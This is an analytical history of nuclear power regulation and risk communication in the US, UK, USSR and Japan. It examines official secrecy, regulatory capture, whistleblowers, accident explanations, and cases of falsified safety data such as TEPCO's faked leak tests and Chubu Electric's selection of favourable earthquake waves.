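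The AEC still kept a good deal of control. Its own employees made up the board that heard the evidence. Its expert advisory committee on reactor safety wouldn't let members or staff take part personally. The committee's chairman, Siess (1972), explained in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* that it gave advice only in agreed written reports. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), opponents also accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The disagreement among the AEC's experts nevertheless came out in the testimony and made the front pages.

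The AEC did act to some extent after hearing its critics, making small but important changes to its requirements in December 1973. Critics who wanted plants closed did not succeed. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records. A committee of the American Physical Society studied reactor safety for a year and found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents, though it urged a major effort to make reactors safer, according to the F.A.S. Public Interest Report's *Nuclear Power Background* (1975). The critics had been right that the AEC had only weak evidence that its safety systems would work, but this did not show that the systems would fail.

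The AEC also withheld findings more alarming than the cooling tests. In 1957, scientists working for it had estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When they updated the study in 1965 for larger reactors, the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the update and refused requests for it from campaigners and a senator. It released the update in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

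It also hoped to draw attention away from those figures with a new study showing how unlikely such an accident was. Wellock quotes James Ramey, the commissioner most doubtful about studying the consequences of an accident: "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, won the commissioners over with a rough early estimate that the chance of a serious accident was about one in a million. After more detailed work, his team's 1974 draft put the chance at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly sixty times higher.

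The study also found, surprisingly, that small leaks, human error and single faults that disable several systems at once mattered more than the large pipe break that had dominated the argument. General Electric, which built reactors, had warned in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps, though the company was also trying to persuade the AEC to rely less on containment. The AEC had wanted the study for reassurance, but it provided a better warning than most of the AEC's critics had. Its calculations were flawed, and the NRC partly disowned it in 1979. Regulators put its lessons to use only after the accident at Three Mile Island that year.

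In 1971 James Schlesinger, Seaborg's successor at the AEC, told the industry not to expect the agency to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to the NRC and research and development to another agency. The change looks like a victory for critics of the AEC's dual mandate, though they had a lot of help in bringing it about.

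President Nixon proposed splitting the AEC mainly to deal with the energy crisis, according to *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident and its background. The industry hoped a separate regulator would win more public trust and license plants faster. Dixy Lee Ray, then the AEC's chairman, said the split would remove "the appearance" of a conflict. The administration proposed no substantial change in regulatory policy and even considered moving the AEC's commissioners straight into the same jobs at the new agency.

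The new regulator soon faced dissent from its own staff. In 1976 Robert Pollard, an NRC safety engineer, resigned and called the Indian Point plants near New York "an accident waiting to happen" because of poorly designed safeguards. The chairman of the company that had built them replied that Indian Point had run for twelve years without harming the public, according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even a plant with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident each year would have about an 89% chance of running for twelve years without one.

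### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, examined what had gone wrong in the plant and how officials had informed the public.

It found that the operator, Metropolitan Edison, had consistently vouched for the plant's overall safety before the accident. The company had also described the reactor's difficulties in weekly press releases, which local journalists did not follow up and often did not understand. Withholding information was therefore less of a problem before the accident than the lack of readers with the time and training to interpret what the company published.

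During the Three Mile Island accident, officials were often confused or didn't know the facts, and neither the company nor the NRC had a specific plan for informing the public. Metropolitan Edison lost its credibility with the press and with state and local officials within three days, partly because it was slow to confirm "pessimistic" news. Some of the delay may have been due to honest ignorance, but Lee Clarke found that the company's representatives also wanted to limit panic. Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, chose not to comment, even when its officials believed that others were giving the public false information.

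On the third day, the White House and the governor agreed that one NRC official, Harold Denton, would make all statements from the site about the plant's condition. This brought some order, but nobody was responsible for collecting information about radiation beyond the site, which was presumably what people living nearby most wanted to know.

The Kemeny Commission also examined whether the press had been alarmist, as many believed. It found that the sources journalists quoted made more reassuring than alarming statements about the state of the accident. In a separate survey of 42 newspapers, most covered the accident much as the news agencies and national papers did, though a few gave a more frightening impression through headlines, graphics and their choice of material. The count of statements doesn't show which ones readers believed. It also doesn't show whether the coverage was too calm,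 because the commission did not try to judge in that analysis how alarming the accident really was. Reporters and their sources had particular trouble with probabilities, including that of a hydrogen explosion.

The nuclear industry responded to the accident in two very different ways. It used advertising and research to win over members of the public who might believe the critics. The US Council for Energy Awareness came to run this campaign, which could have succeeded without any changes to the plants. The industry also set up a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect the plants themselves.

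By the end of 1980, every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO. Five years later, INPO had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million. Its staff inspect plants, accredit training and share reports of mishaps. INPO also ranks the plants at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, but otherwise keeps the results confidential. Executives probably find criticism from their rivals harder to ignore than criticism in a newspaper, because the rivals know that an accident at one plant will hurt them all.

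Confidentiality may make operators more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents people who live beside the lowest-ranked plant from learning its rank, even if a critic suspects it. Outsiders can't prove which plant ranks lowest, so they have to judge INPO by what happened at the plants.

### Counting the outages

The industry spent money on training. It had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and its training staff grew eightfold in the ten years after the accident, while the number of operating plants rose by 66%. In *Learning by Accident*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied unplanned outages to find out whether performance improved too. These outages usually begin when equipment fails or an operator makes a mistake, and about 70% of them started with a scram, the emergency shutdown in which control rods drop rapidly into the core. A scram at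 high power puts great stress on the equipment and can set off further failures, so counting unplanned outages is a reasonable way to track precursors of accidents.

The researchers followed 47 plants, all of which had entered service before 1976, through the end of 1991. The plants had 5,349 operating spells (continuous runs between two outages). The average spell lasted 26 days in 1976–79, 33 days in 1980–85 and 53 days in 1986–91.

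Those averages could mislead. A plant that stands idle for half the year has fewer chances to fail, and the risk also depends on how long a plant has been running and on when it last had major maintenance. The researchers therefore used a method that medical statisticians use to study survival. It treats the risk that a running plant will have an unplanned outage at any moment as

(typical risk at that point in a spell) × (maintenance history) × (this plant in this period).

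The factor of interest is the last one, which shows how a plant compares with its earlier self and with other plants after accounting for the first two. A spell that ended in a planned outage, such as one for refuelling, still counted as evidence that the plant had run that long without trouble.

The average risk of an unplanned outage was 0.80 times its 1976–79 level in 1980–85 and 0.51 times that level in 1986–91. A plant with a 10% chance of an outage over the next few days in the late 1970s would have had about an 8% chance in 1980–85 and a 5% chance in 1986–91. The margins of error are narrow (0.73 to 0.87 and 0.46 to 0.56), so luck is a very unlikely explanation for the decline. The fall between the first and last periods was statistically significant at 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant had a significant rise.

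It is much harder to tell who was responsible for the improvement. The NRC introduced new rules and closer inspections after the accident, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. INPO was also active during this period. David and colleagues say they can't determine from their results how much these efforts contributed, but they give two reasons to think the contribution was large. First, plants usually improve fastest when they are young, but these improved fastest in their second decade, about when slow reforms to training and control rooms would have taken effect. Second, the plants with the worst records, where regulators would have pushed hardest, improved most.

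The second reason is the weaker one. A plant with an unusually bad record in one period will tend to look better in the next simply because its luck returns to normal. The researchers reply that the best plants, whose luck should have got worse, held steady. But if risk was falling everywhere, a lucky plant that was drifting back towards the average might hold steady too. (This doesn't affect the fall in the average itself.)

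The data also cannot separate the regulator's effect from INPO's, because both worked on the whole industry at once. The critics' effect is even harder to isolate, because they would have worked mostly by pushing the NRC, Congress and the companies to act. The companies also had a financial reason to prevent outages, apart from safety. The 27 plants that clearly improved saved a combined total of about $48 million a year on replacement electricity.

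Outages are also an imperfect guide to danger. The reactor with the lowest outage risk in 1976–79 was Three Mile Island's other reactor, which had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident at the reactor next to it. The data support Pollard's warning more strongly, since one of the Indian Point reactors had the third-highest outage risk of the 47, nearly twice the average. But he had complained about the design of its safeguards, and a reactor can run smoothly for years with a badly designed safeguard if the safeguard isn't needed. The data stop in 1991, so they can't show whether the improvement lasted.

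Known safety problems could also remain unresolved for years while performance improved. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee, warned that the shutdown system might fail when an ordinary mishap, such as a loss of feedwater, made it necessary. He thought it would fail about once in every 1,000 attempts. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, which an AEC adviser called "nonsense". Experts in three countries gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The issue remained unresolved for 15 years, according to Wellock.

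Fewer mishaps would have reduced this danger even while the argument went on. At Epler's rate, if 100 reactors each needed an emergency shutdown once a year, the shutdown system would fail on average about once every ten years. Halving the number of emergency shutdowns needed would reduce that to about once every twenty years, even with no repairs to the system.

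## How are accidents explained so that other reactors escape doubt?

People often still accept estimates of the odds of an accident even when an accident has happened. After a meltdown, regulators and companies have to explain why the public should still trust their estimates for other reactors. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, argued in *Disowning Fukushima* (2013) that the usual explanations let experts "disown" the accident. He was writing after the March 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

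He begins with how governments use risk figures. Governments treat a meltdown as so unlikely that they barely plan for one and leave its cost out when comparing energy sources. Before 2011, a commonly quoted figure was one severe accident per reactor every 100,000 years.

His next premise is that accidents happen far more often than such figures imply. About 440 reactors were running worldwide in 2011, so at the quoted rate a severe accident should happen somewhere about once every 230 years. Three happened in the 32 years to 2011, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Even if all 440 reactors had been running throughout, the expected number would have been 0.14, and the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 2,400.

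Explaining away past accidents can make the estimate look plausible. Suppose Three Mile Island is excluded because little radioactivity escaped, and Chernobyl because the reactor was Soviet. Only Fukushima remains, and the estimate implies about a 13% chance of at least one accident in the period, so Fukushima would be only moderately bad luck. Each exclusion may sound reasonable on its own, but together they remove most of the evidence against the estimate.

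Downer sorts the explanations into four "defenses". In the interpretive defense, experts deny that the assessment failed. Engineers design a plant to survive a stated set of threats, called its design basis, and the tsunami at Fukushima was larger than the one in the design basis. The American Nuclear Society suggested that the plant's performance could therefore be considered a success. Downer replies that choosing the right threats is part of the assessment, so a flood beyond the design basis means the assessment was wrong. This seems right, although the engineers who built to the specification may still have done good work.

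In the relevance defence, experts accept the failure but argue that it has no bearing on other plants, for example because the reactor was old or the regulator was weak. Western officials called Chernobyl "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". After Fukushima many people blamed specifically Japanese failings, but an American company had designed the reactors, and 23 of the same type were in use in the United States. Regulators had also reviewed the design repeatedly with newer methods and declared it safe.

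The compliance defence is that the calculations were sound but people broke the rules. Downer takes this more seriously, since people clearly did break rules at Fukushima. He replies that people break some rules everywhere and no rulebook covers every situation, so an assessment that assumes perfect obedience is as faulty as one that misjudges the earthquake risk.

Finally, in the redemption defence, experts admit the flaw and promise they have fixed it. Downer accepts that fixes improve assessments, but nobody can know by how much, because the next accident may have a cause the assessments left out.

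### True accounts and convenient ones

Engineers can reply that some of these accounts are true. When the cooling water in an American power reactor turns to steam, the nuclear reaction slows down, whereas at Chernobyl it could speed up. A regulator who points out this physical difference is not making excuses. Downer concedes that all four defences contain some truth, and that scientists are often right to keep a theory after one bad result. If an amateur finds that water boils at 98°C, for example, the thermometer is probably faulty.

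Downer's case against the promise of a fix is also weaker than the rest. He shows that no assessment can be perfect, but a regulator only needs one that is good enough. He responds by asking how many more accidents it would take to reach that standard.

One way to tell a true account from a convenient one is to compare the explanation with the repairs. If one crew's mistakes caused an accident, similar reactors elsewhere should need better training and not much else. If their owners start replacing hardware, they probably don't believe the explanation. (They may also be acting out of caution, or to please the public, so this is evidence and not proof.)

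One way to assess officials' claims that their own plants are different is to ask how the same claims would have held up at the failed plant the day before the accident. Praise for the plant's engineers would have sounded reasonable in Japan in early March 2011. But it would have been false to say that the Chernobyl reactor slowed down when its water boiled away, and its designers had the measurements to know this. Promises of a fix are easier to judge, because an outsider can ask whether the regulator has ordered it and whether anyone has installed it.

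### Windscale

The Windscale fire of 1957 began while staff were heating the reactor's core to release energy that had built up in its graphite. William Penney, who led the inquiry, concluded that the main cause was a second heating, which the staff had applied too soon and too quickly. His report also explained that competent people might do this because the temperature gauges were placed where the core got hottest in normal running, not during this procedure, and the physicist in charge had no proper manual for the procedure.

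Macmillan's government published its own account that November in a White Paper, an official statement to Parliament. It blamed inadequate instruments and staff misjudgements, which it attributed to weak organisation. The public therefore learned the main causes, but the government withheld Penney's full report for about thirty years, so neither outside engineers nor anyone who wanted to defend the staff could check the details. Macmillan wrote in his diary that the report was scrupulously honest, but that publishing it might endanger an agreement with the United States to share nuclear knowledge.

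Macmillan's assurance that the fire had no bearing on the new power stations was a relevance defence, and it was largely correct about the physics. The Windscale reactor was cooled by air that was blown through the core and released through a chimney. The power stations used carbon dioxide in a closed circuit, and their graphite ran hotter, so it stored less energy. These differences existed before the fire. The Authority also shut down Windscale's other reactor, which had the same design, and never restarted it, which is consistent with the Authority believing its own explanation.

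The assurance was much weaker on organisation. The Authority also ran the power reactors next door at Calder Hall, and changing the coolant does not fix unclear responsibilities or missing manuals. The government seems to have recognised this, because it ordered a review of the Authority's organisation, and in 1959 Parliament passed a law requiring licences for commercial reactors.

### Chernobyl

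The explanation of the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 changed much more. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the staff had committed an improbable series of rule violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, largely accepted this in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which it prepared with the Soviet experts. But the group warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

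INSAG revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), because several of the rules it had said the staff broke had not existed. Nobody had forbidden the staff to run the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat. The chief engineer had authorised them to disconnect the emergency cooling, and normal procedures required them to block one of the automatic shutdown signals at low power.

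The revised report put more weight on two defects in the reactor. First, steam in the core could speed up the reaction, which then made more steam. Second, lowering the control rods could briefly raise the power at the bottom of the core. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod, with water beneath it. When a fully raised rod began to fall, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the power there could rise. Staff had raised nearly all the rods before they triggered the emergency shutdown, and INSAG thought the falling rods had probably been decisive, though it could not be certain.

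Soviet specialists had known about both defects. After an accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad in 1975, the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the science behind the design, called for a faster emergency shutdown system, but nobody built one. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, and the people running the other plants never learned the real causes.

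In late 1983, physicists starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4, measured the rise in power caused by the control rods. The commissions overseeing the work proposed a redesign and a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise. The chief design engineer told the other plants about the problem and promised changes, but none followed. A Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, a nuclear safety official, set out this history in 1991. The commission describes no campaign against the people who gave the warnings. Their superiors apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise, and the matter lapsed.

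After the explosion the Soviet authorities made changes at all the reactors of this type. They told INSAG that they had:

- replaced the control rods and cut the time to insert them from 18 seconds to 12;
- added a separate system of 24 fast rods that could act within 2.5 seconds;
- installed up to 90 extra neutron absorbers in each core and begun using more enriched fuel, to reduce the effect of steam;
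- set a minimum of 700 megawatts for steady running, the rule that the staff had supposedly broken.

Shteynberg's commission pointed out that these repairs don't fit an accident caused only by disobedient staff. INSAG was relying on Soviet officials' account of the repairs, but the changes were specific enough for inspectors to check.

The compliance defence was still partly true. The staff broke a rule by having too few control rods in the core, although the instrument that calculated this rod margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. They also ran the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, and changed the procedure on the spot. INSAG continued to call their actions ill judged. Anatoly Dyatlov, who had been the plant's deputy chief engineer, disputed the revised account as well in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov,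 1995). He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but he had also seen more of the night's events than most of his critics.

Western officials were right that their reactors did not share these two defects. They had less reason to feel superior about ignored warnings, since American regulators had taken 15 years to settle E. P. Epler's concern that a reactor might fail to shut down.

### Two sets of answers in Washington

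After Fukushima, the NRC had to reassure Americans about reactors that were often very similar to Fukushima's. A 2004 guide to risk communication, which Downer quotes, had already advised NRC staff to avoid saying "I cannot guarantee", because such statements contribute to public outrage.

Early on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake, NRC public affairs staff began to circulate the message that engineers design plants for the worst natural events in the local historical record, plus a margin. The message appears in emails that the NRC (2011) later released. The staff soon had longer talking points, divided into a "public answer" and "non-public information". Bill Dedman, an NBC News reporter who had obtained the emails under the Freedom of Information Act, compared the two in *U.S Nuclear Agency, Hailed Record as Fukushima Melted* (2014).

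| Subject | What staff could tell the public | What the non-public notes added |
|---|---|---|
| What happens in a meltdown | American plants are designed to be safe and have several barriers against a release | The molten core may get through the vessel and the containment liner and release radioactive material |
| Effect on licences for new reactors | It is not appropriate to speculate | The accident could call the earthquake rules into question, and staff might have to re-evaluate two new designs |
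| Tsunamis | Regulations require plants to withstand them | Standards vary between plants, the retreat of the sea before a wave needs study, and new standards will not reach draft form for another year |

When anyone asked the NRC what happens in a meltdown, it described the safety features and kept the answer to the question in its press office's background notes.

Dedman had been a target himself. On 16 March he published a ranking of American plants by the risk that an earthquake would damage the core, using estimates that the NRC had published six months earlier. Indian Point, near New York City, had the highest risk. Dedman had checked his understanding with the NRC's earthquake experts. Scott Burnell, an NRC spokesman, then asked the same experts to find errors so that he could demand corrections, but they found none.

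The next day another spokesman, David McIntyre, wrote to a news site that had used the story: "There is NO SUCH NRC REPORT!" He added that the reporter had partial information and an even more partial understanding of the subject. The report existed, and its numbers were the NRC's. McIntyre had a point, though, because the NRC had not ranked the plants, and a ranking can make rough estimates look more precise than they are. Other spokesmen tried to steer journalists away from the story. A New York Times columnist left the figures out because he could not work out who was right before his deadline.

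The agency said in its defence that its staff had been working under extreme stress, with little or no information from Japan, and that the selected emails were misleading. The first claim is well supported. In the NRC's *Japan's Fukushima Daiichi Public Affairs Officer 1 Audio Files* (2011), a set of call transcripts, a staff member says "we don't know anything, because no one is talking to us". The agency's chairman described something like a "fog of war" in its headquarters, according to History News Network's *Records Show Confusion in U.S. at Start of Japan's Atomic Crisis*. The emails also show that on the first day public affairs staff arranged for a reporter to interview an NRC expert about the same earthquake research, which they would probably not have done if they had wanted to hide it.

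But the NRC had its own files on American plants, so confusion about Japan can't explain the evasive answers about them. Eliot Brenner, the head of public affairs, acknowledged to his staff that they knew more than the talking points contained. "We're sticking to this story for now," he wrote. When the energy secretary hesitated on television over whether American plants could survive an earthquake as large as Japan's, McIntyre, apologising for sounding cynical, told colleagues that the secretary should have said yes and should "worry about being wrong when it doesn't".

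On 23 August 2011, less than six months after Fukushima, a smaller earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant harder than its design basis allowed for (Downer 2014, *In the Shadow of Tomioka*). Both reactors shut down safely and restarted that November. The historical record had therefore been a poor guide to the worst earthquake the plant might face, but the safety margin had been large enough.

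### What changed at American plants

The NRC's engineers took Fukushima more seriously than the talking points suggested. In July 2011 a task force of senior staff reported that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that plants could safely keep running. But it also called the rules for extreme events a patchwork and made twelve main recommendations.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment that could keep the fuel cool if the permanent systems failed. It also ordered better gauges for the pools that hold used fuel, and reliable vents for reactors with containments like those at Fukushima. Separately, it told all plants to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with modern methods. These demands were binding and many required new hardware, so the agency evidently thought the Japanese accident was relevant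 to American reactors.

The commissioners who run the NRC rejected some of the other proposals. Staff wanted filters on the vents to trap radioactive material, but the commissioners never required them. In February 2012 they approved two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to adopt the changes prompted by the Fukushima accident. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against the licences for that reason.

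The NRC adopted the permanent rule in 2019 by a vote of three to two. The staff's draft had required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the recalculated floods and earthquakes. The final version required them to protect it only against the hazards in their existing design basis, even where the new figures were worse. The majority argued that the NRC could deal with such plants individually under its existing powers. The dissenters objected that the rule let plants keep preparing for outdated hazards after the agency had made them work out the real ones. The rule also left the guidelines for handling a severe accident voluntary, although an NRC audit in 2011 had found that plants largely neglected them.

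The most serious warnings from the NRC's own staff also concerned flooding. The Oconee plant in South Carolina lies downstream of the Jocassee Dam. Richard Perkins, the lead author of a 2011 NRC report on dam failures, said that Oconee was almost certain to melt down if the dam broke. The agency published the report in March 2012 with passages removed. These included an estimate of the odds that the dam would fail over the next 22 years, according to Huffington Post's *Leaked Report Suggests Long-Known Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants, Safety Advocates Say* (2012). Perkins formally accused the NRC of labelling safety information as security information to hide it.

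Lawrence Criscione, another NRC engineer, sent the agency's chairman a letter about Oconee in September 2012, with copies to members of Congress. The NRC's inspector general investigated him for circulating restricted material, but federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had good reason not to publish how a broken dam could disable a reactor. That reason doesn't apply to the odds of an accidental dam failure, which would hardly help an attacker but matter greatly to people living nearby. NRC staff had estimated those odds at about 1 in 3,600 a year, or 0.6% over 22 years.

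Perkins seems to have exaggerated when he said that a flood from the dam's failure was hundreds of times more probable than the tsunami that hit Japan. Geological evidence suggested that a tsunami of that kind struck the area about once in a thousand years, which would make it more likely than the dam's failure.

In 2010 the NRC got Duke Energy, which runs Oconee, to take interim precautions against the hazard, and in 2012 it required every plant to recalculate its flood hazard, including from dam failures. Duke also agreed to build further flood protection. The engineers' concern therefore had some effect on the plant, but the public learned the odds only because somebody leaked the full report.

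## What did Japan do with insiders' warnings about its reactors?

Japan's nuclear regulators received two important tips from informants about 25 years apart, one before the Fukushima accident and one after it. The earlier tip came from Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for a subsidiary of the American company General Electric (GE). On 3 July 2000 he wrote to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave his real name and address. He said that Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the country's largest utility, had falsified inspection records about cracks in a steam dryer at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. A steam dryer removes water from steam before it reaches the turbines. He also alleged that someone had edited a video to hide the repairs.

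### The tip of 2000

The ministry telephoned TEPCO the next day and asked it to check, according to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*. TEPCO replied that it could not confirm the problem, and officials who inspected the plant in September found nothing. On 25 December they asked TEPCO in writing to look again. Unnamed sources told The Japan Times that the officials enclosed papers with Sugaoka's signature and notes of conversations that named him, which broke the government's policy on protecting informants.

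The inquiry then proceeded mostly by letter. Officials had also asked about a tool that a GE worker had supposedly lost in reactor 1. The tool had been lost in reactor 3, but nobody confirmed this until GE wrote in May 2002. In January 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), a new body still under the industry ministry, took over the case. NISA suggested that TEPCO ask GE about the dryer, and GE answered that the person then in charge had left the company.

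The case grew only when GE supplied more information. In May 2002, GE told TEPCO that there might be 24 other cases and that NISA had asked for the details. By 29 August, when NISA made the affair public, the total was 29.

NISA said it took two years because it needed time to protect the informant and "didn't know whether we had the right to investigate", according to the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* (2002). The first reason is hard to believe, because officials sent Sugaoka's name to the company he had accused. The second is more plausible, because the law on whistleblowers covered a company's employees and he worked for a contractor. But officials had already inspected the plant because of his letter, so they evidently thought they had some powers.

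An opinion column in Reuters Events says that Sugaoka lost his job and that the industry shunned him. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which had no reason to protect TEPCO, wrote that he had already been laid off for another reason. It is unclear whether he lost his job because he was named, but naming him was a serious breach regardless.

On the day it announced the scandal, NISA said the 29 cases had no direct serious impact on safety. TEPCO had delivered its final safety analysis the day before, and the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center says NISA relied on TEPCO's calculations. Two weeks later, NISA reported that six cases might involve a failure to meet technical requirements, mostly because of cracks in the shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround the reactor cores. Five others involved neglect or falsification, and four showed a poor attitude to safety. NISA found nothing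 wrong in the other 14, which it attributed to technical disagreements between TEPCO and GE. TEPCO's own investigation counted 16 cases of misconduct. About half of the suspicions were unfounded, but Sugaoka was right that the company had falsified records.

The most alarming case, which was not among the 29, emerged in September 2002, when a newspaper reported that TEPCO had cheated on leak tests of the containment at Fukushima Daiichi's reactor 1. Outside lawyers confirmed the cheating, which took place in 1991 and 1992. Staff had pumped compressed air into the containment so that it would pass. The containment is the last barrier against a release of radioactivity, so these tests mattered far more to people nearby than a cracked steam dryer did. NISA suspended the reactor's operation for a year. TEPCO's chairman and president had already announced their resignations, and by 2003 the company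 had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

### Why engineers hid the cracks

TEPCO attributed its engineers' failure to report cracks partly to the rules. According to Kuroda's company presentation, *Lessons Learned from the TEPCO Nuclear Power Scandal*, technical standards required a reactor to stay as built and did not specify how much wear was acceptable. Engineers who were confident that a small crack was harmless avoided reporting it because a report could mean a long shutdown.

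Many Western countries had set limits for acceptable defects decades earlier. A former TEPCO vice-president who resigned over the scandal said strong public feeling against nuclear power had kept Japan from doing the same. If so, officials and companies had tried to avoid an argument with critics by keeping a standard that no ageing reactor could meet, which gave engineers a reason to conceal ordinary wear. This doesn't explain the leak tests, where staff faked a result that directly concerned safety.

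The government proposed a law that allowed defects within set limits, made companies' voluntary inspections compulsory, required companies to keep the inspection records and raised the penalties. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center opposed the new limits, arguing that they relaxed safety. The limits were probably an improvement, because a realistic rule is easier to enforce. A more important weakness was that companies did not have to send these records to the regulator.

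A separate committee reviewed how officials had handled Sugaoka's letter. It recommended clearer procedures, better investigators and a proper system for complaints, but did not examine the officials' responsibility. TEPCO created an internal audit department, rewrote its code of conduct and published more about minor faults. At its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, it began attending monthly meetings with local people, including an anti-nuclear activist.

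Reuters Events reports that in 2007 TEPCO admitted concealing at least six emergency shutdowns at Fukushima Daiichi and an accidental seven-hour chain reaction. These events predated the reforms, but the company had not disclosed them in 2002, when it was supposed to be revealing what it had hidden. Any earlier count of accident precursors at the plant would therefore have been too low.

### What had changed by 2011

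TEPCO's handling of a tsunami estimate suggests that the reforms had not extended to the largest risks. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the older reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. They based the estimate on a government panel's view that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench. Executives asked a civil engineering society to study the method instead of ordering new defences. TEPCO gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant.

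In its June 2012 accident report, TEPCO described the figure as a trial calculation without a firm basis. Japanese courts acquitted former executives of criminal negligence, in a case that ended in 2025, because the judges did not think the estimate was reliable enough to require the executives to shut down the plant. Doubt about the estimate is a reasonable defence of the decision not to shut down, but a weak one for keeping the figure from the regulator for more than two years, because NISA could have judged for itself how reliable it was.

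Parliament's inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), reported in July 2012 that regulators, including NISA, and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. It blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". Regulators once told operators that they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for this. NAIIC called the relationship regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees.

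The ties were also personal. Between 1959 and 2010, four former senior ministry officials served in turn as vice-presidents of TEPCO, according to Reuters Events. The Japan Times reported that at least 87% of executives at nine utilities gave money to the governing party in 2001, and that executives of the same rank gave nearly the same amount. TEPCO said that its directors had donated as individuals. The donations totalled only 33.9 million yen, or about 150,000 yen per donor, so they seem more like a custom than a way of buying particular decisions.

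NISA had also tried to influence what the public heard. In July 2011 Chubu Electric, which runs the Hamaoka plant in central Japan, told the government that before a 2007 public meeting about using plutonium fuel there, NISA had asked it to get residents to ask favourable questions. Chubu said it had refused. An outside panel appointed by the ministry later confirmed that officials had interfered in several such meetings. Planting questions is worse than hearing objections without acting on them, because it also hides from the audience how much opposition there is.

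After the accident, the ministry's energy agency hired an advertising company to monitor blogs and Twitter for inaccurate posts about nuclear power and radiation so the agency could publish corrections. The Tokyo Shimbun newspaper reported the plan in July 2011. Some rumours about radiation were false and could have hurt people, so correcting them was a legitimate aim. But the ministry that promoted nuclear power was deciding which posts were inaccurate, while TEPCO itself was making misleading statements.

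TEPCO spoke of "core damage" at Fukushima until May 2011, when it acknowledged that fuel had melted down. Outside lawyers hired by TEPCO reported in June 2016 that its president, Masataka Shimizu, had instructed a vice-president not to say "meltdown" during a press conference on 14 March 2011. For years TEPCO had maintained that the term had no agreed definition, but its own emergency manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core. Its estimate for one reactor on 14 March was 55%. TEPCO was withholding information, even though "core damage" was literally true.

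### How the earthquake data went wrong at Hamaoka

In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and gave its work to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. Moving regulation out of the industry ministry ended the dual mandate. The NRA could also apply new safety rules to existing reactors, and operators had to pass its review before restarting them.

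Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart reactors 3 and 4 at Hamaoka. All the plant's reactors had been idle since 2011, when the government asked Chubu to stop them because of the danger of a very large earthquake offshore. To pass the review, the company had to estimate the strongest shaking that the plant might face, and the NRA broadly accepted its figure of 1,200 gal in September 2023. (A gal is a unit of acceleration, and gravity at the earth's surface is about 980 gal.)

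The estimate relied on computer-simulated earthquake waves, which vary because the simulations use random numbers. Chubu Electric told the NRA that it generated 20 waves for each case and used the one closest to their average. Chubu's *Summary of the Report* (2026), which it submitted to the ministry and the NRA that March, described two other methods that its staff had actually used.

In Method 1, which began by about 2012, staff generated many sets of 20 waves and chose the set whose representative wave suited them. In Method 2, which began in 2018, they chose a wave that suited them from a pool of perhaps 2,000, then picked 19 others that made it look closest to the average.

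A made-up example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose each wave has a single strength, and that these strengths follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. An honest set of 20 waves usually gives a representative wave within about 5 of 100. Someone who generates 100 sets and keeps the one with the weakest representative can get it down to about 88. With Method 2, the same person can take the 20 weakest of the 2,000 waves, which average about 47, and present one from the middle of that group as typical.

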